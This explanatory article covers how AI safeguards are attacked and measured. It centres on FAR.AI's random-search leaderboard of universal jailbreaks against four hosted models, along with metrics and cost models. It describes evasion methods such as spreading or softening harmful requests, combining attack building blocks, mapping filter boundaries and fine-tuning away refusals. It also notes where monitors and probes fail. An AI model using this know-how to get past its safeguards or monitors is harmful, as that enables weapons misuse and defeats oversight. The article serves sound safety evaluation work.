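# Robustness of AI safeguards: automated prompt search and structural attacks

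## What protects a language model from misuse, and how is that protection attacked?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. A model that can explain how a vaccine works may also be able to help someone use biology, chemistry or computer security to do serious harm, so developers add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop it from giving harmful help. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, lists the usual kinds in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards.

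Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own computers and users send it text. This lets the developer place checks between users and the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training as the first line of defence, though not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It also describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

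### One request on its way through a hosted system

When a user asks a hosted model for help making a chemical weapon, the request may first go through an input filter. This filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, that scores text for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers therefore decide what share of harmless traffic they are willing to block, then measure how much harmful traffic the filter catches at that setting.

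An input filter has to classify a prompt before the model has produced anything. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers got past the company's earlier input filter by spreading a harmful request through harmless material, so that no single part looked dangerous. A filter that reads one message at a time can similarly miss a harmful aim that emerges only over a whole conversation.

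If the filter passes a request, the model may still refuse it, but how reliably it does so depends a good deal on wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests, wrote each at three levels of explicitness without changing its aim, and sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. The model complied at least once with 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect. Graders marked the answers against the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when softened, two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer, which suggests that the softer versions were not simply milder requests.

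Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can run a monitor over that text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its tests of commercial models, recommends this because the reasoning may reveal that the model is complying with a harmful request even when the final answer is encoded or translated. The monitor works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newest flagship model is harder to monitor in this way.

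An activation probe does without the text. As a model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and the probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version,

p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ stands for the activations at one token, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs very little. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1% for a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

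Timm and colleagues argue that such monitors can be harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's understanding of the response it is producing. But if indirect wording leads the model to represent a request as less harmful, a probe on those representations is likely to underestimate the harm too. Karne tested three detectors of this type, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Among the most indirect requests, the detectors caught 66 to 71% of those Gemma refused, but only 21 to 24% of those it answered.

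The output filter comes last and reads the response. Usable harmful help has to appear there in some form, however well the request was disguised. But a filter that reads only the response can miss content whose meaning depends on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found this gap in Anthropic's earlier system and addressed it with a classifier that reads the prompt and response together. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) surveyed 272 papers collected up to May 2026 in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of review article in computer security). They add that checking the output cannot undo an action the model has already taken, which matters for models that run programs or send messages.

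Some safeguards work beyond a single exchange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection alongside trained refusals and classifiers, and describes a stricter refusal policy for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's monitors also now process more context for high-risk users.

Layers of protection can miss the same requests, so multiplying their failure rates can overstate how well they work together. If two filters each missed a tenth of harmful requests and failed independently, the pair would miss one in a hundred. But when Karne tested seven monitors, 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests together more often than independence would predict. The best pair reduced the number of softened requests that reached the model unflagged and got an answer from 153 to 108 of the 344, but it also flagged more harmless prompts. At the pair's false-alarm rate,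 the best single monitor let through 116. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, however, probes and external classifiers appeared to pick up complementary signals, and the combination did better than either alone. The two results are compatible, since Anthropic trained its classifiers for a narrow set of weapons-related topics, whereas Karne tested general-purpose monitors on a wide range of harms. The benefit of a second layer therefore has to be measured for each system.

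### What counts as a successful attack

A judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether a response amounts to harmful help. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in their own *SoK*, define the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. They deliberately exclude the jailbreak prompt because the attacker may have changed the request beyond recognition, and the judge must decide whether the response serves the original purpose.

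The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. For a set S of requests,

ASR = (1/|S|) Σ Y(s),

with Y(s) equal to 1 if the judge finds the response to request s harmful and 0 otherwise. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and it can be far higher. An attempt with a 1% chance of success, repeated 100 times independently, succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Karne's count of requests that drew at least one compliant response in eight is an ASR@8, although the only "attack" there was a change of wording.

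Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate (ASR) describes a whole configuration: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. A low ASR does not necessarily mean that the model is safe. On the models they ran with full access to the internals, 20.3% of requests got a harmful answer when asked plainly but a harmless one after an attack rewrote them. The figure was 4.2% on hosted models. In some cases, the rewritten request was too difficult for the model to understand.

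The judge's errors also affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and counted a success only when all three scores passed their thresholds. On 600 human-labelled responses, this combined judge wrongly reported success in 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those rates held for every subject, an attack that truly worked on 80% of requests would have a measured ASR of about 62%. The judge clearly tends to undercount jailbreaks, but by different amounts in different subjects. It missed a third of the real ones in biology and about a ninth in cyber.

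A single successful jailbreak may be luck, or may produce one harmful paragraph of no practical use. Evaluators worry more about universal jailbreaks, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with AI companies, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many interactions a harmful project would need. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target queries in a domain, while Timm and colleagues require it to work on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests. A jailbreak that works on 60% of the requests would therefore meet only the first definition.

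All these figures cover only inputs that somebody tried. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no input in a stated set can change a safeguard's decision.

### What attackers know, and whether they use the responses

An attacker with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer of a hosted model does. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its internal states. Hong and colleagues also describe a gray-box setting, in which the attacker gets limited extra information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

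People often run this question together with another: does the attacker use the target's responses to choose the next attempt? The two vary separately.

| | Ignores the target's responses when choosing inputs | Uses the target's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | Draw many prompts from a fixed set of variations and count the successes | Revise a prompt after each refusal and keep the changes that helped |
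| **White-box access** | Work out one input from a filter's published weights and send it unchanged | Run the model locally and adjust an input step by step, guided by its outputs and internal states |

Xu and colleagues compare 34 attack methods, listing access and feedback in separate columns. All six white-box methods use feedback, but only some of the black-box methods do. White-box attacks without feedback (the lower left cell) are possible, but researchers have had little reason to develop them because someone who holds the weights can usually run the model too.

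Random search draws prompts from a fixed set of variations without using the responses to choose the next one, and it normally belongs in the upper left. The attacker revises an adaptive attack based on the target's responses or on knowledge of its defence. Adaptive attacks include the right-hand column, and also the lower left when the attacker has fitted the input to a known filter.

In a structural attack, the attacker uses knowledge of how a particular model or filter works to choose the attack. This does not require white-box access. If a filter blocks one text and passes another that is nearly identical, the attacker learns something about where the filter's decision boundary lies, and enough such comparisons give a rough map of it. Hong and colleagues list families of black-box methods that work this way. Some use queries to estimate the direction in which a small change to the input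 would most affect the result, which a white-box attacker could compute directly. Others build a substitute model that approximates the target's decision boundary and study the substitute.

White-box access does not by itself make an attack structural. Someone with a complete copy of a model can still draw prompts at random, without using the weights. The line between adaptive and structural attacks is less clear, because a search that keeps whatever works may exploit a regularity in the filter that nobody, including the attacker, has described.

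Published taxonomies classify attacks differently. Hong and colleagues divide them first into black-box and white-box attacks, which matches the rows of the table, and then by mechanism. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven types by dominant mechanism and record access as a property of each method. Timm and colleagues distinguish static attacks from dynamic ones, which use the live target's responses or internals to search iteratively for a prompt that works on that specific model. Dynamic attacks correspond roughly to the right-hand column, and all of them are adaptive.

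Static attacks include more than random ones, however. FAR.AI's leaderboard used 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced tester assembled by hand. Both sets were static because the target's responses did not influence the next prompt. Even a follow-up message is static if its wording is fixed in advance. None of these schemes has a separate category for structural attacks, which can occur with black-box or white-box access. Structural attacks can also be static when the attacker works from a filter's published weights.

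### Why open-weight models are a separate case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The outer layers of protection then work only as long as the person running the model wants them to. An input filter, for example, is a separate program that the user can leave out. OpenAI has released a filter model, and its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, says that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. This choice is reasonable for a company building a public service, but it offers no protection against a user who is also the operator. Account restrictions disappear as well, since there is no account.

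The refusal training inside the model remains, but the user can change that too. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) can overwrite it, and so can direct edits to the weights. Hong and colleagues treat these as separate threats from prompting because they require control over the model that customers of a purely hosted service don't have. *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, FAR.AI's overview of its research in this area, concludes that until someone finds safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing an "evil twin" that is just as capable but doesn't refuse harmful requests.

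Some hosted services fall in between, letting customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, also from FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning combined with jailbreaks can remove safeguards from both proprietary and open-weight models. A company that hosts the altered model can still apply its own filters, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

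The attack success rate (ASR) of prompts sent to a bare open-weight model measures only its refusal training, and even a very low ASR is little evidence that the model would remain safe if a user retrained it. Timm and colleagues tested only hosted models, so their results reflect whatever combination of protective layers each provider had in place at the time. Open weights still matter to the security of hosted systems, because an attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a hosted model whose internals they can't access.

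## What has large-scale random search over prompts found?

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the results of a random search against four hosted models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The team ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model and counted the universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. It found 63 on Grok, 18 on Gemini, and none on Claude or GPT. An experienced tester chose another 500 attacks by hand, which included hundreds more universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini but still none on the other two.

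### How FAR.AI built the search

Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online jailbreaking communities, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team usually kept the idea but rewrote the text, because providers tend to patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks.

Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request and could serve as attacks on their own. The rest modify an attack: 21 add material around the request, 17 change the form in which the model receives it, and 6 are fixed messages to send after the first response. A complete attack has one request-carrying block, a set of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. These rules allow more than 10^8 combinations, so 1,000 random attacks sample less than one in 100,000 of them.

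FAR.AI spread the random attacks evenly over the 23 request-carrying blocks, about 43 for each, and drew everything else uniformly at random. The tester who assembled the other 500 had to keep the same even spread but chose what to combine with each block based on experience of what tends to work. The tester didn't tune these attacks to any particular model or domain, so 500 attacks aimed at one model's weakest domain might well have done better.

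The 360 harmful requests fall into five domains of 72 each: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and two outside specialists rated each of these. The other half are less technical but state a harmful aim openly. An attack has to work on both types to count as universal, since one that succeeded on all 36 technical requests in a domain and none of the others would reach only 50%. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where some technical questions also have legitimate uses. When FAR.AI asked the four models to classify the requests, they either rated each one harmful or blocked the question, with a single exception.

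The team also sent every request ten times with no attack. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT to one each, and Claude to none. All four models therefore normally refused these requests, so the success of the universal jailbreaks was due to the attacks.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, not counting follow-ups. To save money, FAR.AI tested in three stages and dropped weak attacks early. It first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 4. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. Finally, it ran the attacks that were left on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and any that succeeded on 54 or more counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. FAR.AI applied these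 thresholds separately in each domain, so an attack dropped in biology could continue in cyber.

The early thresholds are low because a small sample can easily make a good attack look bad. Suppose that an attack truly works on 75% of requests and that its successes are independent. Its chance of passing the first stage is

P(X ≥ 4) ≈ 0.97, where X ~ Binomial(8, 0.75).

An attack that works on only 25% of requests has an 11% chance of passing the first stage, and then less than a 1% chance of passing the second. The first stage used 60,000 prompts per model, about a ninth of the full number, and should have rejected very few attacks that the judge would have counted as universal.

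### How many attacks worked

Each count below is the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain. An attack that was universal in three domains counts once.

| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Yield | Chosen by hand, of 500 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

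Timm and colleagues describe the advantage of expert choice as roughly an order of magnitude. The raw counts are about 6 times higher for Grok and 13 times higher for Gemini, but the tester had only half as many attacks, so expert choice did about 12 times better per attack on Grok and 26 times better on Gemini. On average, finding a universal jailbreak on Grok would take about 16 attacks drawn at random, or one or two chosen by the tester. On Gemini it would take about 56 random attacks, or two or three chosen ones. FAR.AI estimates from the random results that finding one universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

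If the random sample is even roughly representative of the 10^8 combinations, more than a million of them are universal jailbreaks for Gemini and several million are for Grok, so blocking only the 18 or 63 that FAR.AI found would make very little difference. However, attacks that share most of their blocks are likely to work for the same reason, so there would be fewer separate weaknesses than jailbreaks. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two pools together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini. These are distinct combinations, but the counts do not discount near-duplicates, whereas Timm and colleagues' cost estimates do.

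The yield of a random search also depends on which blocks are in the pool. If FAR.AI had added 20 useless blocks to the 67, random attacks would have succeeded less often even though the models were just as vulnerable. The 1.8% yield on Gemini therefore reflects both the model and the pool. Comparing it with the 6.3% on Grok is still fair because both models faced the same attacks.

The hand-chosen attacks also tended to work in more domains. Most universal jailbreaks from the random pool worked in only one, whereas many more of the tester's worked in three or more. Broader attacks are more useful to an attacker who wants help with several parts of a project. The difference also suggests that the tester's selections relied on general weaknesses in how these models handle disguised requests, rather than gaps in one subject.

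### Why biology was different

Random search found universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini in every domain except biology. The tester's attacks found none in biology on Grok 4.5 either.

This is likely because the providers put extra filters around this subject. FAR.AI recorded how often each provider's system blocked a plain request, with no attack applied, before the model generated anything. The figures below are averages over the two types of request.

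| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemistry | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

On Grok and Gemini, random search failed only in biology, which is also the only domain where the outer system stopped most plain requests. This is consistent with the argument for layered safeguards, because in the other domains an attack on Gemini had to get past little more than the model's own refusals and any later checks.

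But blocking before generation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of plain chemistry requests before generation, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in chemistry. Most of its protection there must have come from refusal training or a check on its reasoning or output. Grok's outer system, by contrast, blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests. If it had blocked the same share of disguised ones, no attack could have succeeded on more than 61%, well short of the 75% threshold. Random search still found universal jailbreaks there, so those attacks must have got many requests through that the filter would have blocked in plain form.

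FAR.AI also tested some earlier models. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak in any domain, whether attacks were chosen at random or by the expert tester. The tester found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the tester found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall. SpaceXAI appears to have strengthened the safeguards in biology without making the model harder to attack in other domains. An average over all domains could have hidden that improvement.

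### Does random search find the real weak points?

Random and hand-chosen attacks tended to succeed in the same places. Timm and colleagues took the average attack success rate (ASR) of each pool in each of the five domains on Grok and Gemini, which gives ten pairs of figures, and compared the two rankings. They used Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks in a pair. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result was 0.93. With ten pairs, this means that the squared differences add up to about 12, against 330 for a complete reversal.

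FAR.AI concludes that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did not find different kinds of vulnerability. If this is right, random search is useful despite its low yield, because a developer could use a cheap automated test to learn where a model is weak without hiring an expert for every domain.

Because FAR.AI combined the blocks at random, it could estimate the effect of each one by comparing attacks that included it with attacks that didn't, much as in a randomised experiment. The five blocks that the tester favoured most strongly, compared with random choice, all raised the success rate. Five that appeared in the random attacks but not in the tester's made little difference or lowered it. So a beginner who studied the random results would probably have made many of the choices that the tester made from experience.

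The rank correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on ten cells from two models. If both methods found Grok weaker than Gemini in every domain, but their rankings of the domains within each model were unrelated, the coefficient would still average about 0.76. If both methods also found biology the hardest domain to attack on each model, and their rankings of the other domains were unrelated, it would average about 0.88. The observed correlation is higher, but most of the agreement could come from Grok being easier to attack than Gemini and biology being harder to attack than the other domains.

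Both pools also used the same 67 blocks, and FAR.AI made the tester spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 blocks that carry the request. If a model had a weakness that none of the blocks could expose, both methods would miss it, and their rankings would agree just as well. The finding therefore shows that an expert and a random generator succeed in the same domains when given the same blocks, but not that an expert with other blocks would find nothing new.

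The comparison leaves out Claude and GPT because there were no universal jailbreaks on those models to locate. Developers would most like to know whether random search reliably finds weak points in such cases. A fairer test would let experts attack a model however they liked after random search had failed to break it, then check whether they succeeded in the domains where random attacks had come closest.

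### What FAR.AI left out

All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which adapt to the target's responses or internals, because these would take too many resources. They write that searching against the live target is feasible for a handful of prompts, but not for thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests.

Excluding dynamic attacks is a reasonable choice for a test that has to treat many models alike, but it affects the models unequally. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust targets, where dynamic attacks can be particularly effective. Dynamic attacks could only have added to the many failures already found in Grok and Gemini, but they could have exposed failures in Claude and GPT, where the test found none.

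Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 commercial models ranked differently when tested with single prompts than in conversations where the attacker adapts. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but the differences went in both directions. One Amazon model did rather badly on single prompts, but attackers succeeded less often against it in the adaptive conversations than against any other model.

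FAR.AI tested the models only as chatbots. Each attack consisted of a user message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the judge scored the model's reply. The models had no programs to run or long tasks to carry out. A safeguard that reliably catches a written explanation of a cyberattack may do worse when the same work is spread over dozens of small actions, none of which looks harmful alone. The leaderboard's cyber results therefore apply to advice about attacks and are weak evidence about a model that carries one out.

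The judge did not check whether the instructions in a response were correct or how much they would help a real attacker, so a universal jailbreak that produced confident nonsense would count in these results. Some earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers. Timm and colleagues cite newer work that found this loss of quality disappearing as models become more capable, and argue that the loss is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 448 to zero. Their argument is convincing for the comparison between models, but less so for the danger of any particular jailbreak.

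*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that Claude and GPT held against the specific attacks in the test, but calls this result "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI tests models for many frontier developers before release, as its chief executive Adam Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. This work gives FAR.AI useful experience but also a possible conflict of interest, because it ranks the industry it works with, although it ran the same attacks on all four models and gave each company the findings before publication.

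### The Minimal Standard as a floor

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a pass mark called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It defines a set of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. To pass, a developer must deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered combination from reliably getting harmful help in the five domains. One universal jailbreak in one domain is therefore enough to fail, and Grok and Gemini failed by a wide margin.

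The standard is meant to support conclusions only about models that fail it. A model that passes may still be open to attacks outside the set. Failing is more informative, according to Timm and colleagues, because other developers already defend their products against the same attacks with publicly described methods, so a company that fails can't say the problem is unsolved.

That argument depends on how easily one company can adopt another's defences. Timm and colleagues write that developers can meet the standard "simply by implementing" known best practice, but also that the strongest safeguards in the test appear to result from more than a year of work, beginning with systems that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in mid-2025. Both statements may be true, since the second company to build something can learn from the first. But a developer can't copy a year of testing and adjustment from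 a paper, so the standard is probably better evidence of how much a company has invested than of whether it has overlooked an easy fix.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often safeguards block ordinary users' legitimate requests. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain. Claude's outer system blocked 100% of the plain harmful requests in all five domains, but the figure would be the same if it also blocked half of all legitimate questions about vaccines. A later project, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), introduces an index that scores models on how well they balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks.

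A public standard may become less informative as companies prepare for it. FAR.AI suggests that developers generate millions of combinations from the same kinds of blocks and use them to improve their safeguards. That should make the models safer against these attacks, which is the purpose of a minimum standard. But outsiders could then infer less from a pass about how a model would respond to other attacks, unless FAR.AI keeps adding techniques that developers haven't trained on. It says it will revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

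Governments could still find a floor useful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes it as a condition for public-sector purchases and as a way to decide which models and domains need closer testing. The second use seems stronger, because an automated test that can rule out a weak model for a few hundred dollars leaves experts more time to test the others.

### Other ways to score resistance

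A count of universal jailbreaks depends on a threshold, and an attack that works on 74% of requests adds nothing to it. MLCommons, an association that develops shared industry benchmarks, uses a continuous measure. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, take the prompts from an existing safety test, measure how often a model responds safely, then apply widely known jailbreaks to the prompts and measure again. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

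Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

A model that responds safely to 95% of the plain prompts and 70% of the attacked ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. The same automated judge scores both runs, so if it is equally strict each time, much of its bias cancels out. Goel and colleagues also report results on a five-level grading scale, and suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each type of harm before releasing a product.

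The gap measures how much protection a model loses, so even an unsafe model can have a small gap. If another model responds safely to only 60% of plain prompts and 50% of attacked ones, its gap is 10 points, although it gives far more harmful answers than the first model in both conditions. Readers need the starting grade as well to interpret the gap. This problem hardly arises in FAR.AI's test, because the four models refused almost every plain request, so the attack success rate nearly equals the loss of protection.

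The two methods also treat rare but reliable attacks differently. Suppose a benchmark applies 100 jailbreaks equally often to a model that is otherwise perfectly safe, and one of them always works. The safe rate falls from 100% to 99%, a gap of one point that most readers would ignore, but FAR.AI would report a universal jailbreak. Since an attacker can find the one that works and keep using it, FAR.AI's count is the better guide to deliberate misuse. The gap better measures how well a model withstands the ordinary mixture of known jailbreaks that users try.

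Goel and colleagues' version 0.5 was a trial of the method, with version 1.0 planned for early 2026. They tested only open-weight models and anonymized the results, as MLCommons requires for benchmarks still in development, so the results can't be used to check FAR.AI's ranking of commercial models.

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard with each major model release, but it appears to have published no new results by the end of November 2026, although all four companies have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, a safety company that collects attacks through public competitions, covers some of these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was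 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's yields. A yield of 1.8% means that 18 attacks in 1,000 each worked on most of a domain's requests, whereas a 1.4% chance of a break may come from many different attacks that each work only once. Still, a 1.4% chance per attempt gives about even odds of at least one break in 50 independent attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

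## What can be inferred when a search finds nothing?

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal jailbreaks may still exist among the combinations FAR.AI could have drawn, since it tried fewer than one in 100,000 of them. But the result limits how common universal jailbreaks can be among those combinations.

Suppose that a share d of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. A single random draw misses them with probability 1 − d, so n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − d)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

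(1 − d)^n = 0.05, so d ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − d) is close to −d when d is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n draws without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 draws the limit is 0.3%, which in a space of 10^8 combinations still allows about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

If the true number is smaller than that, the search could easily have missed all of them:

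| Share that works | Number in 10^8 | Chance that 1,000 random draws find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 300,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |

To bring the limit down to 100 working combinations, a tester would need about 3 million draws without a success.

The 95% means that if d were 0.3% or more, a search of this size would find nothing at most one time in 20. This is different from a 95% probability that d is below 0.3%, which would also depend on what one believed about the model before the search.

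FAR.AI's draws were not fully independent either, because the team spread them evenly over the 23 building blocks that carry the harmful request. The overall limit still holds if d is an average that gives each block equal weight. But each block appeared in only about 43 random attacks, and the limit for 43 draws is 6.7%. A block could therefore produce a universal jailbreak in one in fifteen of its combinations, and the search would still have a 5% chance of finding none of them.

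The 500 attacks that the expert tester chose weren't drawn at random, so they can't simply be added to the 1,000, but they are still evidence. On Grok and Gemini, the tester's attacks were about 12 and 26 times as likely to succeed as random ones. If the tester had a similar advantage on Claude and GPT, and if the 500 attacks were comparable to independent draws, then finding nothing would put d below roughly 0.02 to 0.05%. This bound is much tighter than 0.3%, but it relies on an advantage measured on two weak models, and the tester's experience may help less on a model trained against the same tricks.

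All these limits apply only to attacks that FAR.AI's generator could produce. Even a billion draws would provide no information about attacks that use other building blocks or adapt to the model's answers.

### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI also expresses robustness as the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, which it calculates in two ways. The headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 for Grok's 63 jailbreaks and $5,000 for Gemini's 18.

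Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and that an average ignores whether the successes are variations on one idea. They therefore also model an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order. This attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, tests the survivors on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

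cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (V / W) × R.

The price of one attempt, c, comes from the number of tokens used and the provider's public prices. The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets K₁ = 8 attempts, and the share s that passes this screen gets K = 103 in total. If a tenth of the candidates pass, the average is 17.5 attempts, compared with 103 for an attacker who tests every candidate in full.

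The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample that can distinguish an attack with a true success rate of 85% from one with a rate of 75%, with an 80% chance of accepting the stronger attack and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one.

The attacker expects to go through V / W candidates, where V is the size of the pool and W is the number of successes in it, with doubtful ones counted as fractions. An attack that FAR.AI measured at 50% or below counts as 0, one at 75% counts as a little over a third, and one at 90% or above counts as almost 1. If the pool has 1,000 candidates and W is 10, the attacker goes through 100 on average.

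R raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another. For each pair, FAR.AI divides the number of blocks that both attacks use by the number that either uses, leaving out blocks common to the whole pool. If m equally good attacks all overlap by the same fraction ρ, the formula reduces to

R = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correction multiplies the cost by 5.5 when ten attacks have an overlap of one half, and leaves it unchanged when they have nothing in common. This is hard to justify for the attacker that FAR.AI describes, because someone drawing candidates at random will find one of ten working attacks just as soon whether or not the ten are alike. The correction therefore probably overstates the cost of a single search. It would make more sense for an attacker who has to find another jailbreak after the provider has blocked the first.

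The modelled attacker's costs for the two weaker models are as follows.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The choice of method matters more for comparing domains than for comparing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* identifies cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. In the single-attacker model, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. This may be because Grok's cyber jailbreaks are numerous but similar, which lowers the average spend and raises R. A developer deciding which domain to fix first would reach opposite conclusions from the two methods.

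The order of the models is more stable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the pass marks and the other settings, Grok always cost less to break than Gemini, and Claude and GPT always cost more than both. Removing the screen, however, raised Gemini's median cost across the five domains from $393 to $3,300 and Grok's from $164 to $925.

None of these figures includes the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI says they measure how hard an attack is to find, rather than a market price. They also leave out the chance of getting caught. An attacker who screened 300 candidates on 8 requests each would send 2,400 harmful prompts to a company that may be watching for them.

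### Why $14,200 is not a minimum

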